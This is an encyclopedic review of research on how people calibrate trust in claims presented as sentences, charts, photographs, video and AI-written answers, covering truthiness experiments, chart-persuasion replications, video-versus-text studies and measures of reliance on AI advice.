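# How people calibrate trust in AI evidence presented in different formats

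## What formats, accounts and calibrated trust are

People learn about the world from many kinds of material, including a neighbour's remark, a newspaper chart, a photograph, a video clip and, increasingly, an answer that an AI system has both written and illustrated. Research on calibrated trust examines whether people believe such material as much as it deserves. It draws on studies of how operators use autopilots and other automation, on the psychology of advice and persuasion, and on the philosophy of testimony, which concerns believing something because another person says so. A narrower question concerns format, the form in which a claim or its support appears. The same claim can appear as a sentence or a chart, and it is not obvious whether the difference does or should affect what people believe.

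### One claim in four forms

Suppose a town closes one end of Mill Lane to cars, and residents dispute whether traffic there has fallen. A woman who lives on the lane says, "There's hardly a car now." The council publishes a bar chart showing an average of 2,400 vehicles per weekday before the closure and 1,500 since. Somebody posts a photograph of cars queuing down the lane. A resident asks an AI system, which answers in two confident paragraphs that traffic has fallen by more than a third and adds its own chart.

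An account is a version of what happened or what is the case. The resident, the council and the AI answer all support the account that traffic fell, while the photograph suggests that it did not. A reader might side with the council for several reasons. She may find bar charts persuasive, which would be an effect of format. She may have noticed that the chart rests on many days of counting and the photograph on a single moment, which is a difference in information. Or she may trust the council more than an anonymous poster, which would be an effect of source. In ordinary life, format, information and source change together, because councils own traffic counters and publish charts, while passers-by own phones and post photographs. We therefore can't tell from her choice alone which of the three persuaded her.

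The AI answer is the hardest of the four to classify, because the same system writes the claim, draws the chart and describes where the figures came from. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 answers from public collections of chatbot conversations, all containing a checkable claim or recommendation that the user went on to respond to. Of these, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The gap is wide, although the second figure may be too low because saved conversations do not always preserve the sources that a user saw on screen. A phrase such as "according to the council's counts" can lead a reader to attribute a claim to the council instead of the AI, without giving her anything to check.

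An experiment on format therefore has to hold the information and the source fixed. One group might read "The council counted 2,400 vehicles on an average weekday before the closure and 1,500 after it", while another sees a bar chart with the same numbers and the same council's name. If the groups then differ in what they believe, the format caused the difference. To test the source, the experimenter keeps the chart and changes the name beneath it. To test the information, she keeps the chart format and the name but changes 1,500 to 2,300. If two of the three change at once, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Random assignment does not solve this, because it makes the groups of people alike but does not change the materials they see.

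Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report two comparisons that show how easily several factors can change at once. Their participants answered reasoning questions, many of them about physics and probability, and then took advice from an adviser whom the experimenters had told which answer to defend. In one experiment, some participants discussed each question with an AI adviser and others saw a single line stating its answer. On the last question, the adviser always defended a wrong answer when the participant was confident in the right one. It persuaded 42% of people in conversation and 17% with the single line. This difference may not be due to format alone, because the conversation could supply arguments and the line had none. In another experiment, AI advisers succeeded 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, but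 the material differed as well as the source, because a typical AI message was about four times as long as a human one. Neither comparison was meant to isolate format, and each shows only which of two combinations of factors persuades more.

Some formats cannot be cleanly separated from the information they carry. The photograph of Mill Lane also records the weather, the makes of the cars and the length of the shadows, which is more than a sentence of reasonable length could include. Nor can a photograph express a qualification such as "usually", as a sentence can. An experimenter can at most equalise the information that bears on the claim in dispute.

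### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard definitions in automation research. It treats trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that another person or a machine will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged or accepting an answer. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales and reliance by counting what people accept or do.

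Trust, in their words, "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems they don't fully trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated AI systems poorly for accuracy but still relied on them heavily. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

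Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable its object is. Lee and See call trust beyond a system's capabilities overtrust. They also describe two other properties of trust that are important for evidence: resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. Someone who knows that an AI system is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% credence has the right level of trust on average, but cannot tell good answers from bad ones. To be fully calibrated, their trust must also match how dependable the system is in each case.

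Over-reliance and discrimination are both measures of behaviour. Over-reliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, while under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Discrimination is the difference between how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and they warn against using the rate of agreement as the measure. People can agree with an AI system because they had already reached the same answer, and they can agree with it when it is wrong.

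### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured both reliance on AI predictions and self-reported trust in the same people. They asked 298 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw grades and background data for 15 students and judged, with the help of an AI prediction, whether each student would graduate or drop out. The researchers fixed the predictions so that 11 were right and 4 were wrong. About half the participants saw the prediction immediately. The others had to give their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the prediction. Participants did not learn during the tasks whether their decisions were correct, and they all filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

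Reported trust and the rate of agreement with the AI correlated at only 0.25, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Participants who had answered first accepted more of the wrong predictions, but the order of steps had no direct effect on the trust they reported, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the increase in over-reliance. People who rated their own knowledge of the field as low reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much.

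The averages in this study also show how agreement can mislead. People agreed with the AI on 73.3% of tasks, exactly the share it got right, so their reliance looks perfectly calibrated on that figure alone. Their own final accuracy was 73%. Because every task had two possible answers, it follows from these two figures that participants accepted about 82% of the right predictions and about half of the wrong ones. The scenario was imaginary and the decisions had no consequences, so the exact rates may not carry over to real offices. The increase in over-reliance is even less certain to hold generally, since Spillner and colleagues note an earlier experiment in which answering first reduced it.

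Ratings are sometimes more sensitive than decisions to how accurate an adviser has been. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants received no feedback on their answers, and the AI adviser had been right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, always one they felt unsure about, between 88% and 90% took its advice whatever its record. Yet they had noticed something about its accuracy. When asked how often the adviser had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the accurate one 3.0 and the other two 4.0.

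### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI system gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. One group of people sees the answers in display A, and a comparable group sees the same answers in display B. A judgment counts as correct when someone accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 63 (90%) | 56 (80%) |
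| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 21 (70%) | 6 (20%) |
| Answers accepted in all | 84 | 62 |
| Correct judgments | 63 + 9 = 72 | 56 + 24 = 80 |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 60 points |

Display A is worse than the other display for users who want true beliefs, even though they accept more answers with it (84 versus 62), a measure a company might track. Users make 72 correct judgments with A, only two more than if they accepted all 100 answers without reading them. An acceptance rate that matches the system's accuracy doesn't guarantee that users can tell right answers from wrong ones either. If a display led them to accept 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, they would accept 70 in all, the same as the number that are right, but they would have no discrimination because they would accept 70% of both the right answers and the wrong ones.

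B's advantage depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Its users reject seven more right answers than A's users, but they accept fifteen fewer wrong ones. A would be the better choice if rejecting a right answer did more than about twice as much harm as accepting a wrong one.

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two ways the displays differ. Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong ones, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is d′ = z(H) − z(F). The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures willingness to accept answers, and a value below zero means that a person leans towards accepting. Display A gives a d′ of about 0.76 and a c of about −0.90; display B gives 1.68 and 0. A change of format could affect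 either quantity. If it only lowers the criterion, people accept more answers, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart. Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports similar accuracy across its conditions, although people demanded less evidence when the AI system was designed to recommend an answer.

In practice, people can be poor at telling good AI advice from bad. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on topics ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. This 14-point gap covers only disagreements, so it is not directly comparable to the invented figures. People mostly erred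 by sticking to their own opinion, and Berger and colleagues conclude that they used the AI's advice too little as well as too indiscriminately.

There are three main competing views of what format contributes to such patterns. The first is that format sways belief more than its value as evidence warrants, so even a nonprobative picture, which relates to a claim but gives no evidence for or against it, can make the claim seem truer. The second is that content and source matter more than format, and that most of the apparent power of a chart or photograph comes from its information or its source. The third is that format is itself evidence of how an account was made, and that its weight depends on its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable an item of that kind would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

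## The view that pictures and graphs persuade beyond their evidence

If a format persuades people beyond the evidence it adds, the AI system's chart of Mill Lane should make a reader more confident that traffic fell, even when the chart only repeats figures she has just read. An old snapshot of the lane should also make her more confident, though it cannot show whether traffic rose or fell. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments with such "nonprobative" photographs, which relate to a claim but do not help show whether it is true.

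### Photographs beside claims

In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of 80 celebrities, one at a time. Half the names came with a photograph of the person at work. The photograph of John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, showed him at a podium with microphones and a flag. The students had about three seconds to say whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true. Because a photograph might seem to hint that the person was alive, another group judged the opposite claim, "This famous person is dead". The experimenters tested 92 students in New Zealand, then repeated the experiment with 48 students in Canada and a new set of names.

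In both countries, students said "true" more often when a name came with a photograph. This happened with claims that the person was dead as well as claims that the person was alive, so the photographs can't have worked simply by suggesting that the person was alive. The effect was clear only for celebrities the students hardly knew. Newman and colleagues call the effect "truthiness", the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut.

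Photographs had the same effect on judgments of general knowledge. Seventy students judged whether statements such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches" were true. Half the statements appeared beside a picture of their subject (here, macadamia nuts). Students judged more of the illustrated statements true, mainly among the difficult ones, which people get right about half the time. Newman and colleagues measured all these effects as changes in the criterion, here the willingness to say "true". After excluding variation due to other factors, they found that photographs accounted for 5% of the variation in the criterion in the New Zealand celebrity experiment, 19% in the Canadian one and 9% in the trivia one.

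The finding has held up in later tests. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports several replications. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) found that the effect lasts beyond the first few seconds, and *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (The Jury Expert, 2013) reports that it lasts up to two days. However, Eryn Newman is an author of all these experiments, and replications from one network of researchers are weaker support than the same number from separate laboratories.

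Truthiness is less clearly an effect of format. Most of these comparisons set a claim with a photograph against a claim on its own, so the photograph adds information as well as changing the format. One experiment came closer to separating the two. Fifty-four Canadian students judged claims about little-known celebrities, and half of them saw short descriptions where the others saw photographs. The description of John Key would read "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". Descriptions raised acceptance of the claims about as much as photographs did. With only about 27 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but its results don't suggest that photographs persuade more than descriptions do. Related material in general seems to persuade people, whether it is a photograph or a description.

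### From ease to belief

The leading explanation relies on processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads, pictures or understands something. Suppose a student sees the name John Key and the claim that he is dead, and doesn't know whether it is true. She first looks for thoughts that fit the claim, since people tend to search for support before objections. Some psychologists also hold that understanding a sentence involves treating it as true, so that rejecting it takes a further step. With only the name, she finds very little. With a photograph of him, she can see that he is a politician, perhaps from Australia or New Zealand, and can more easily imagine a news report of his death. She notices how easily these thoughts come but not that the photograph is the reason, and she takes the ease as a sign that the claim is true. Newman says in Medical Xpress' *Scientists discover the truth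 behind Colbert's 'truthiness'* (2012) that when information comes to mind easily "it 'feels' right".

Trusting a picture or graph beyond its evidence is a mistake, but it comes from a habit that often works. People judge a claim partly by whether it fits what they know, whether it is coherent and whether others believe it. Claims that pass these tests are usually easier to process, because they are coherent or people have heard them before. Ease of processing is therefore a fallible sign of truth, and anything else that makes a claim easier to process can mislead. For example, repetition, rhyme and a readable colour contrast all make people more likely to accept a claim.

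Newman and colleagues could not tell from their experiments which step persuaded people. The feeling of ease might persuade them directly, or a photograph might help them produce "pseudoevidence", thoughts and details that seem to support the claim but do not. A student who notices the microphones and decides that such a prominent man must still be alive has relied on a bad reason, whether or not it came to her easily.

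Cardwell, Henkel and colleagues (2016), in *Nonprobative photos rapidly lead people to believe claims about their own (and other people's) pasts*, tested whether photographs make claims easier to believe even when people have first-hand knowledge. In the first of five experiments, 89 students read the names of 40 obscure animals, such as the shoebill. They "gave food" to some by moving a bean from a bag to a bowl, and "took food" from others by moving a bean back. After a 30-second break, they saw the names again and judged the claim "I gave food to this animal". Half the names now came with a photograph of the animal, which never showed it eating. Photographs made students more likely to believe that they had fed an animal. The photographs were genuine, unlike the AI-edited images that can also create false memories.

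Two other results fit the ease explanation. A separate group of people said that thoughts about an animal came to mind more easily when they saw its photograph, and in the fifth experiment the effect was stronger for unfamiliar animals, where a photograph adds most. It is less clear whether ease explains why photographs increased belief in positive claims about the past but not in negative ones. Cardwell and colleagues think it does, citing evidence that ease favours positive judgments. But in the celebrity experiments photographs also increased acceptance of "This famous person is dead", which hardly seems positive. Either the two kinds of claim differ in some other way, or ease is only part of the explanation.

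### Whether people read a picture as support

When someone says that turtles are deaf and holds up a photograph of a turtle, listeners may take the photograph as an attempt to support the claim, because they normally assume that what a speaker presents is relevant. In an experiment the speaker is a researcher, whom participants have little reason to distrust. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, call this explanation the illusion-of-evidence account. If this account is right, truthiness, the tendency to believe a claim more when an uninformative photograph accompanies it, has more to do with trust in speakers than with pictures and is more reasonable than it looks.

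Most experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a related picture both makes a claim easier to imagine and looks like support for it. Zhang and colleagues found a type of claim for which the explanations predict different results. Their participants judged claims about prices three months ahead, such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Roses". Earlier research suggests that people first consider the subject of such a sentence, here shrimp, and then compare it with the other item. A photograph of shrimp should therefore make the sentence easier to process, while a photograph of roses should make it harder. If people instead treat pictures as support, either photograph should make them more likely to accept the claim.

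The first experiment had 603 participants and the second had 597. Each participant judged 12 statements. Some people saw statements about familiar things that are easy to picture, and others saw statements about unfamiliar ones. The second experiment repeated the first but removed the name labels from the photographs. The table gives the share of statements that people called true.

| | No photograph | Photograph of the subject | Photograph of the other item |
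|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to picture, first experiment | 52.6% | 61.5% | 49.7% |
| Hard to picture, second experiment | 51.0% | 58.0% | 52.1% |
| Easy to picture, first experiment | 53.6% | 54.0% | 45.8% |
| Easy to picture, second experiment | 52.3% | 53.8% | 47.0% |

A photograph of the subject raised acceptance by 7 to 9 percentage points when the subject was hard to picture, but made almost no difference when it was easy. A photograph of the other item lowered acceptance by 5 to 8 points when the subject was easy to picture, but had no reliable effect otherwise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results support the ease-based explanation but not the illusion-of-evidence account.

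Zhang and colleagues make a good case. A photograph of roses made people doubt a statement about shrimp and roses, which should not happen if people treat any related picture as support. A defender of that view could reply that a photograph makes the item it shows seem important, so people expect that item's price to rise. Zhang and colleagues answer that this does not explain why the effects depended on how easy the subject was to picture. But they inferred that ease from the pattern of answers and did not measure it during the experiments. The result also concerns photographs that add no evidence, so it doesn't show that people ignore a speaker's intentions when a picture might be evidence.

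The conditions of these experiments probably favour truthiness. Zhang and colleagues told participants to go by intuition, nobody could have known the answers, and only some of the claims had photographs. Ease affects judgment more reliably when it varies from one claim to the next, so the effect may well be smaller in a document that illustrates every claim. The effect also depends on the picture. In the 2015 experiments by Newman and colleagues, an unrelated picture, such as a trash can beside the claim about macadamia nuts, could make people less likely to accept a claim.

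Even when a picture does raise acceptance, the harm depends on which claims it accompanies. Suppose pictures lead people to accept another 8 in every 100 unfamiliar claims, whether the claims are true or false. If half the claims are true, people accept four more truths and four more falsehoods, so they make as many correct judgments as before. If 70 of the 100 are true, they make about three more correct judgments, and if 30 are true, about three fewer. Pictures would therefore do the most harm when someone uses them mainly to illustrate false claims.

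### Graphs and the look of science

Graphs might persuade even more than photographs, since many people associate them with science. In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab published three experiments on this idea (described in Preston, *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*, 2014). In the first, 61 people read about an imaginary drug. According to the text, 87% of people without the drug caught a cold, compared with 47% of those who took it. About half the participants also saw a bar chart of the two figures. When asked whether the medication really reduces illness, 96.6% of those who saw the chart said yes, compared with 67.7% of those who did not (Newswise, *Blinded by Non-Science*, 2014).

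The 29-point difference is far larger than any of the effects of photographs, but it is based on very few people. Ten of the 31 people who saw only text said no, compared with one of the 29 who saw the chart.

The chart might have worked only by repeating the numbers, so in the second experiment, with 56 students, Tal and Wansink repeated them in the text for those who saw no chart. The students who saw the chart still believed more strongly in the drug, and the difference was larger among people who said they believed in science. In the third experiment, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Just Seeing Charts and Graphs Makes Drug Claims More Credible* (2014), 57 people read about another invented drug, and those who saw its chemical formula expected it to work for two hours longer. Tal's explanation was that charts and formulas create a "halo of scientific validity".

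Wansink's later record casts some doubt on this work. He retired after a Cornell investigation into academic misconduct, and The Cornell Daily Sun's *Food Science Researcher Brian Wansink Faces Two More Retractions* (2018) reported that 15 of his papers had been retracted. The chart paper had not been retracted as of March 2018, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and reached the same results. A reanalysis gives some protection against calculation errors, but it can't show whether new participants would respond in the same way. The replication atlas run by FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, lists one replication attempt, which FORRT's *Blinded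 with science* records as failed.

That attempt was *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018), which reports four experiments with 623 people in total. Dragicevic and Jansen expected the persuasive effect to reappear and wanted to know whether it came from better understanding, since a chart can make the same information easier to grasp than a sentence does. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking students, about half an hour later, for the percentage by which the drug reduced illness. Dragicevic and Jansen object that this tests memory for a number that appeared in the text, and that the sample was too small to exclude a substantial benefit from the chart.

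The persuasive effect did not reappear in Dragicevic and Jansen's four replications. In the first, which had 123 participants, 90% of those who saw only text said that the drug reduced illness, against 87% of those who also saw the chart. The chart had little room to persuade because so many people were already convinced. That can't explain the results of the other three experiments, in which people rated their belief on a nine-point scale. In the second, those who saw only text gave an average rating of 6.5, which left room for the chart to raise it. There was no evidence of a persuasive effect in the second or third experiment, and in the fourth, with 160 Americans, people believed in the drug less when they saw the chart. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain this reversal, though they suggest that a bar labelled "Control" may have reminded people that the figures came from a clinical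 trial and deserved caution.

Dragicevic and Jansen also tested understanding. Participants imagined 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and estimated how many would still catch one if they took it. In the first experiment, the best answer was 11, because 20 × 47/87 is about 10.8. The average error was about a third smaller with the chart. The differences in the other three experiments also favoured the chart, but were smaller and could have been due to chance. Pooling all four experiments, they found that the chart probably helped understanding a little and probably reduced persuasion.

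The largest gap between the original experiments and the replications is among people who saw no chart. In Tal and Wansink's second experiment, this group rated the drug 4.7 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.5 in the matching replication. The original effect may therefore be partly due to unusually sceptical readers in the text-only groups. A two-bar chart that repeats the text does not seem to make it more persuasive, but charts could still persuade in other settings. Dragicevic and Jansen cite earlier work by Pandey and colleagues, who found charts more persuasive than tables for people without strong opposing views but could not tell whether the information or its appearance caused this.

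A similar claim about brain images has much the same history. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that students rated the scientific reasoning in a neuroscience article higher when it came with an image of the brain. Bar graphs did not raise the ratings, which counts against the idea that any scientific-looking display will persuade. Robert Michael and colleagues began their 2013 study by repeating the original experiment. They tested 197 people and found no hint of an effect, according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*.

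There is better evidence that irrelevant neuroscience persuades people when it appears in the text of an explanation. Dragicevic and Jansen cite experiments in which it made explanations more satisfying and convincing, and others in which meaningless mathematics raised the perceived quality of research abstracts. These findings support Tal's general suspicion that people are too easily impressed by signs of science. But the participants were responding to what a passage said, so the findings do not show that adding a picture or a graph makes a claim more persuasive.

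### Chart style and credibility

A chart's style affects how credible people say it is. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked 148 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a chart's message was credible. Plain bar charts averaged 5.04, charts with bars made from images of real objects averaged 4.88, and cartoon-style charts with hand-drawn lettering averaged 3.76. The styles differed in several ways at once, so a second experiment, with 160 people, varied the features separately. For each of four topics, participants ranked six versions of a chart from least to most credible.

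Typeface mattered most, with hand-drawn lettering lowering a chart's credibility ranking by about 2.75 places out of six. Cartoon-style bars lowered it by about one place. Colour raised it by about one place over greyscale, although Song and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Their results for image-style bars are hard to use because the paper reports them inconsistently. The abstract lists these bars among the features that enhanced credibility, but the ranking experiment placed them below plain bars on most topics, and the discussion treats the two as about equal.

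Song and colleagues suggest that plain charts benefit from familiarity, because decades of software with similar default typefaces and layouts have led people to associate that look with scientific detachment. This is close to Tal's idea of a halo, except that the halo comes from a particular style of chart. However, 22 of the 160 participants ranked plain charts as the least credible.

The experiments measured ratings of credibility and did not test whether anyone came to believe a different claim about carbon emissions or Olympic medals. Someone who finds hand-drawn lettering unprofessional may still accept what the chart shows. Spillner and colleagues found that ratings of trust in AI predictions can differ widely from actual reliance on them. The method may also exaggerate the importance of style, because all six versions carried the same data and message, leaving participants little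 except appearance to rank. When Song and colleagues allowed some people in the first experiment to answer that neither chart was more credible, the preference for plain charts over cartoon-style ones weakened but remained.

### The same runners in eight formats

An older experiment provides better evidence that format can change people's conclusions, because it compared those conclusions with an external standard. In *Does Evidence Presentation Format Affect Judgment* (1998), participants predicted runners' marathon times. They received information about each runner's age, earlier performances, training and motivation in one of eight formats: a table of numbers, a short text, a longer biographical story or one of five types of bar graph.

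They then estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact. If someone makes very different predictions for highly motivated and less motivated runners who are otherwise alike, that person gives motivation a heavy weight. Regression, a statistical method, can estimate these weights from a set of predictions even when several facts vary at once.

People who read the text or the story relied most heavily on motivation and earlier performance, and made the most accurate predictions. The paper explains this with a theory that people make decisions by building an explanation from the evidence. Text or a story may make it easier to see how a runner's determination and past races are connected, whereas a graph shows them as separate bars.

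The result supports the claim that format matters, but not the idea that graphs are especially persuasive. Participants were not deciding whether to believe anyone, and the bar graphs led to less accurate predictions than the prose. The result also doesn't show that prose is generally better. Past races are presumably a good guide to a runner's next time, so a format that leads people to rely on them will make predictions in this task more accurate. A story that led people to rely just as heavily on a vivid but irrelevant fact would make their predictions less accurate.

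## The view that content and source matter more than format

People who hold this view can accept that format affects trust, but they think its effect is small compared with the effects of content and source. Suppose a reader learns that a council counted 1,500 vehicles a day on Mill Lane. She should believe the figure about equally whether she reads it in a sentence or sees it in a chart. Her belief should change more if the figure were different, or if it came from an anonymous poster instead of the council. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that present the same information in two formats.

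### The same political messages on video and in writing

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) used two experiments with 7,609 Americans to test the common expectation that video persuades more than writing. The first used 48 professionally made political advertisements on subjects such as climate change, healthcare and the minimum wage. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19, such as a news clip of Donald Trump discussing testing and a demonstration of handwashing.

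For each of three or four messages, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcript reproduced all the speech and described the important things on screen, so the two versions carried nearly the same information.

In one clip, Senator Bernie Sanders argued for free public college. Participants who watched it or read the transcript rated how strongly they believed that Sanders had said this. Everyone, including those who did neither, rated how much they agreed that public college should be free. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers vary.

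| | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video compared with text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share the message, video compared with text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more, video compared with text | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the message, text compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

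These effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen viewer would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, where 50% means no difference. For a difference of 0.08, the figure is about 52%. Across all 72 messages, video's largest estimated effect on agreement was smaller than its smallest estimated effect on belief that the event happened.

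Wittenberg and colleagues describe video's advantage over text as "minimal" in their title, which is fair in absolute terms but less so relative to the effect of the content. Reading an advertisement's transcript raised agreement by 0.07 over receiving nothing, and watching the advertisement raised it by a further 0.08, roughly doubling the effect. They acknowledge that as much as half of video's persuasive effect came from something other than the information in it. A campaign that already has a script might reasonably pay to film it.

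Video's advantage could be larger or smaller outside the experiments. Participants had to pass a test showing that they could and would watch a clip, whereas people scrolling through social media may stop for a video and skip a paragraph. But a well-written article is probably more persuasive than a transcript with descriptions of the pictures. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after each message, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts.

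### Believing that it happened and agreeing with it

Someone can be certain that Sanders called for free college and think him wrong, or doubt the quotation but find the argument good. Video makes a message clearly more believable but hardly changes political opinions. A study that measured only opinions would therefore miss most of the effect of format, and researchers who measured only believability might wrongly conclude that video changes opinions.

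Footage of Sanders speaking is better evidence of what he said than a transcript, which might misquote him, but it is no better as evidence about how to fund colleges. A careful person would therefore let video affect their belief that he said something more than their views on college funding, which is roughly what participants did. As far as Wittenberg and colleagues knew, all the clips were authentic, so participants were also right to believe more strongly that the events had happened. But because the experiments included no fakes, they can't show whether video helps people tell real events from invented ones.

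This distinction limits how far the results support the view that format matters little. Many disputes are about whether something happened, such as whether cars queued down Mill Lane on a particular morning. In those disputes, the relevant effect is the one on belief that the event happened, which is the larger of the two.

### Realistic tweets, documents and newspaper pages

Political scientists often ask people to respond to an imaginary crisis, and some have worried that a plain description is too artificial to produce realistic answers. *Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?* (Harris and Lin-Greenberg, 2024) tested whether a more lifelike presentation changes people's conclusions. In three experiments, some people read plain text and others saw the same information as a realistic graphic.

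The first two experiments had 1,511 American participants. In one, President Biden responded to attacks by Iranian-backed militias with a threat on Twitter, which appeared either as plain text or as an image of a tweet, with the date and like button. The graphic did not change how likely people thought he was to carry out the threat, or whether they expected Iranian officials to believe it. People who saw it were more supportive of his handling of the crisis, but this difference did not clearly reappear when Harris and Lin-Greenberg repeated the experiment with 1,206 new participants. They had tested several outcomes, and with enough tests one is likely to show a difference by chance.

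The second experiment used a supposedly leaked intelligence report about Russian involvement in chemical attacks in Syria. People who saw an image of the report, with an official seal and serial number, were less likely to think it was a real intelligence document than people who read a plain description. The same thing happened in a second sample, with North Korea in place of Russia. Harris and Lin-Greenberg suspect that the image looked wrong because they had left out markings such as "Top Secret", though participants may instead have doubted that an online survey would show them a real leak. The image did not reliably change whether people believed the report's claims, so format affected judgments about the item more than judgments about its message, as it did with political video.

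The third experiment, with 1,793 participants, directly compared the effects of format and content. It repeated an earlier study in which people considered whether the United States should attack a terrorist laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons. Some participants learned that the nuclear strike would be more effective, and others that the two would work equally well. This information sharply changed which strike they preferred. Reading it in an imitation newspaper article rather than plain text made no detectable difference, although those who saw the newspaper version spent about 34 seconds less reading.

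These results are good evidence that making a scenario look realistic has little effect. They are weaker evidence about trust, because participants in two of the three experiments had little reason for suspicion. In one, the researchers told everyone that the president had made the threat, so a realistic tweet added no evidence that he had. In the other, the newspaper article was openly fictitious. Only the leaked report gave participants a reason to question whether the item was genuine, and it was the only case in which the effect of format replicated.

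### Pictures beside corrections

Truthiness suggests that even uninformative pictures could make corrections of false beliefs more convincing, but also that a picture illustrating the false belief might strengthen it. In *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words*, Whitehead, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for both effects in six experiments, with final samples of 136 to 640 people, and found neither.

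Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how true they thought scientific claims were. One false claim was that encephalitis is an inflammation of the liver. They then saw corrections for about six seconds each, such as "Encephalitis is a condition that involves an inflammation of the brain, not the liver". Some corrections appeared alone, and others came with a picture. In the first experiment, the picture showed the mistake (a liver), sometimes with a red X beside it. In the second, it showed the right answer (a brain), sometimes with a green tick. Participants then rated the claims again.

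In the first experiment, belief in the false claims fell by 2.55 points with text alone, 2.56 with a picture of the mistake and 2.52 with the picture and a red X. The results were similar in the second experiment, where belief fell by 2.39 points with text alone, 2.41 with a picture of the right answer and 2.36 with the picture and a tick.

Whitehead and colleagues asked again after a delay, because people usually remember pictures better than words. After one week, belief had fallen by 2.28 points for text-only corrections and by about 2.4 to 2.5 for those with pictures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Belief in uncorrected claims fell by only 0.43. Pictures made no reliable difference after two weeks either, or when the researchers measured belief in the right answer instead of the mistake. The last experiment included two false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, but so few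 participants believed them at the start that it provides little evidence about corrections of more serious misinformation.

Pictures may have worked in the truthiness experiments but not here because people in those experiments judged claims they knew little about and had nothing else to go on. Here, a short sentence gave people the answer, and a picture of a brain added nothing to the word "brain". Whitehead and colleagues expect that pictures could help when a correction is hard to follow, as a diagram might help someone understand how DNA copies itself. That benefit would come from better information or understanding, so it would be consistent with the view that content matters most.

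### Source, repetition and pictures together

None of these experiments shows how the effect of a picture compares with that of a source. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, varied both in the same experiments, along with repetition. In the first two experiments, Norwegian students rated 60 statements on social issues from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). A statement about the University of Oslo, for example, could be attributed to the university, to a furniture restorer or to no source. Half the statements had a related but uninformative picture. In the second experiment, participants had read half the statements a few minutes earlier.

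The third experiment, in Germany, presented statements as headlines in a layout like Facebook's. The sources were well-known news outlets or invented ones with names such as "KKN". The table shows how much each factor raised the average truth rating.

| | First experiment (87 people) | Second experiment (91 people) | Third experiment (64 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible source compared with doubtful source | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
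| Repeated statement compared with new statement | not varied | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Picture compared with no picture | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

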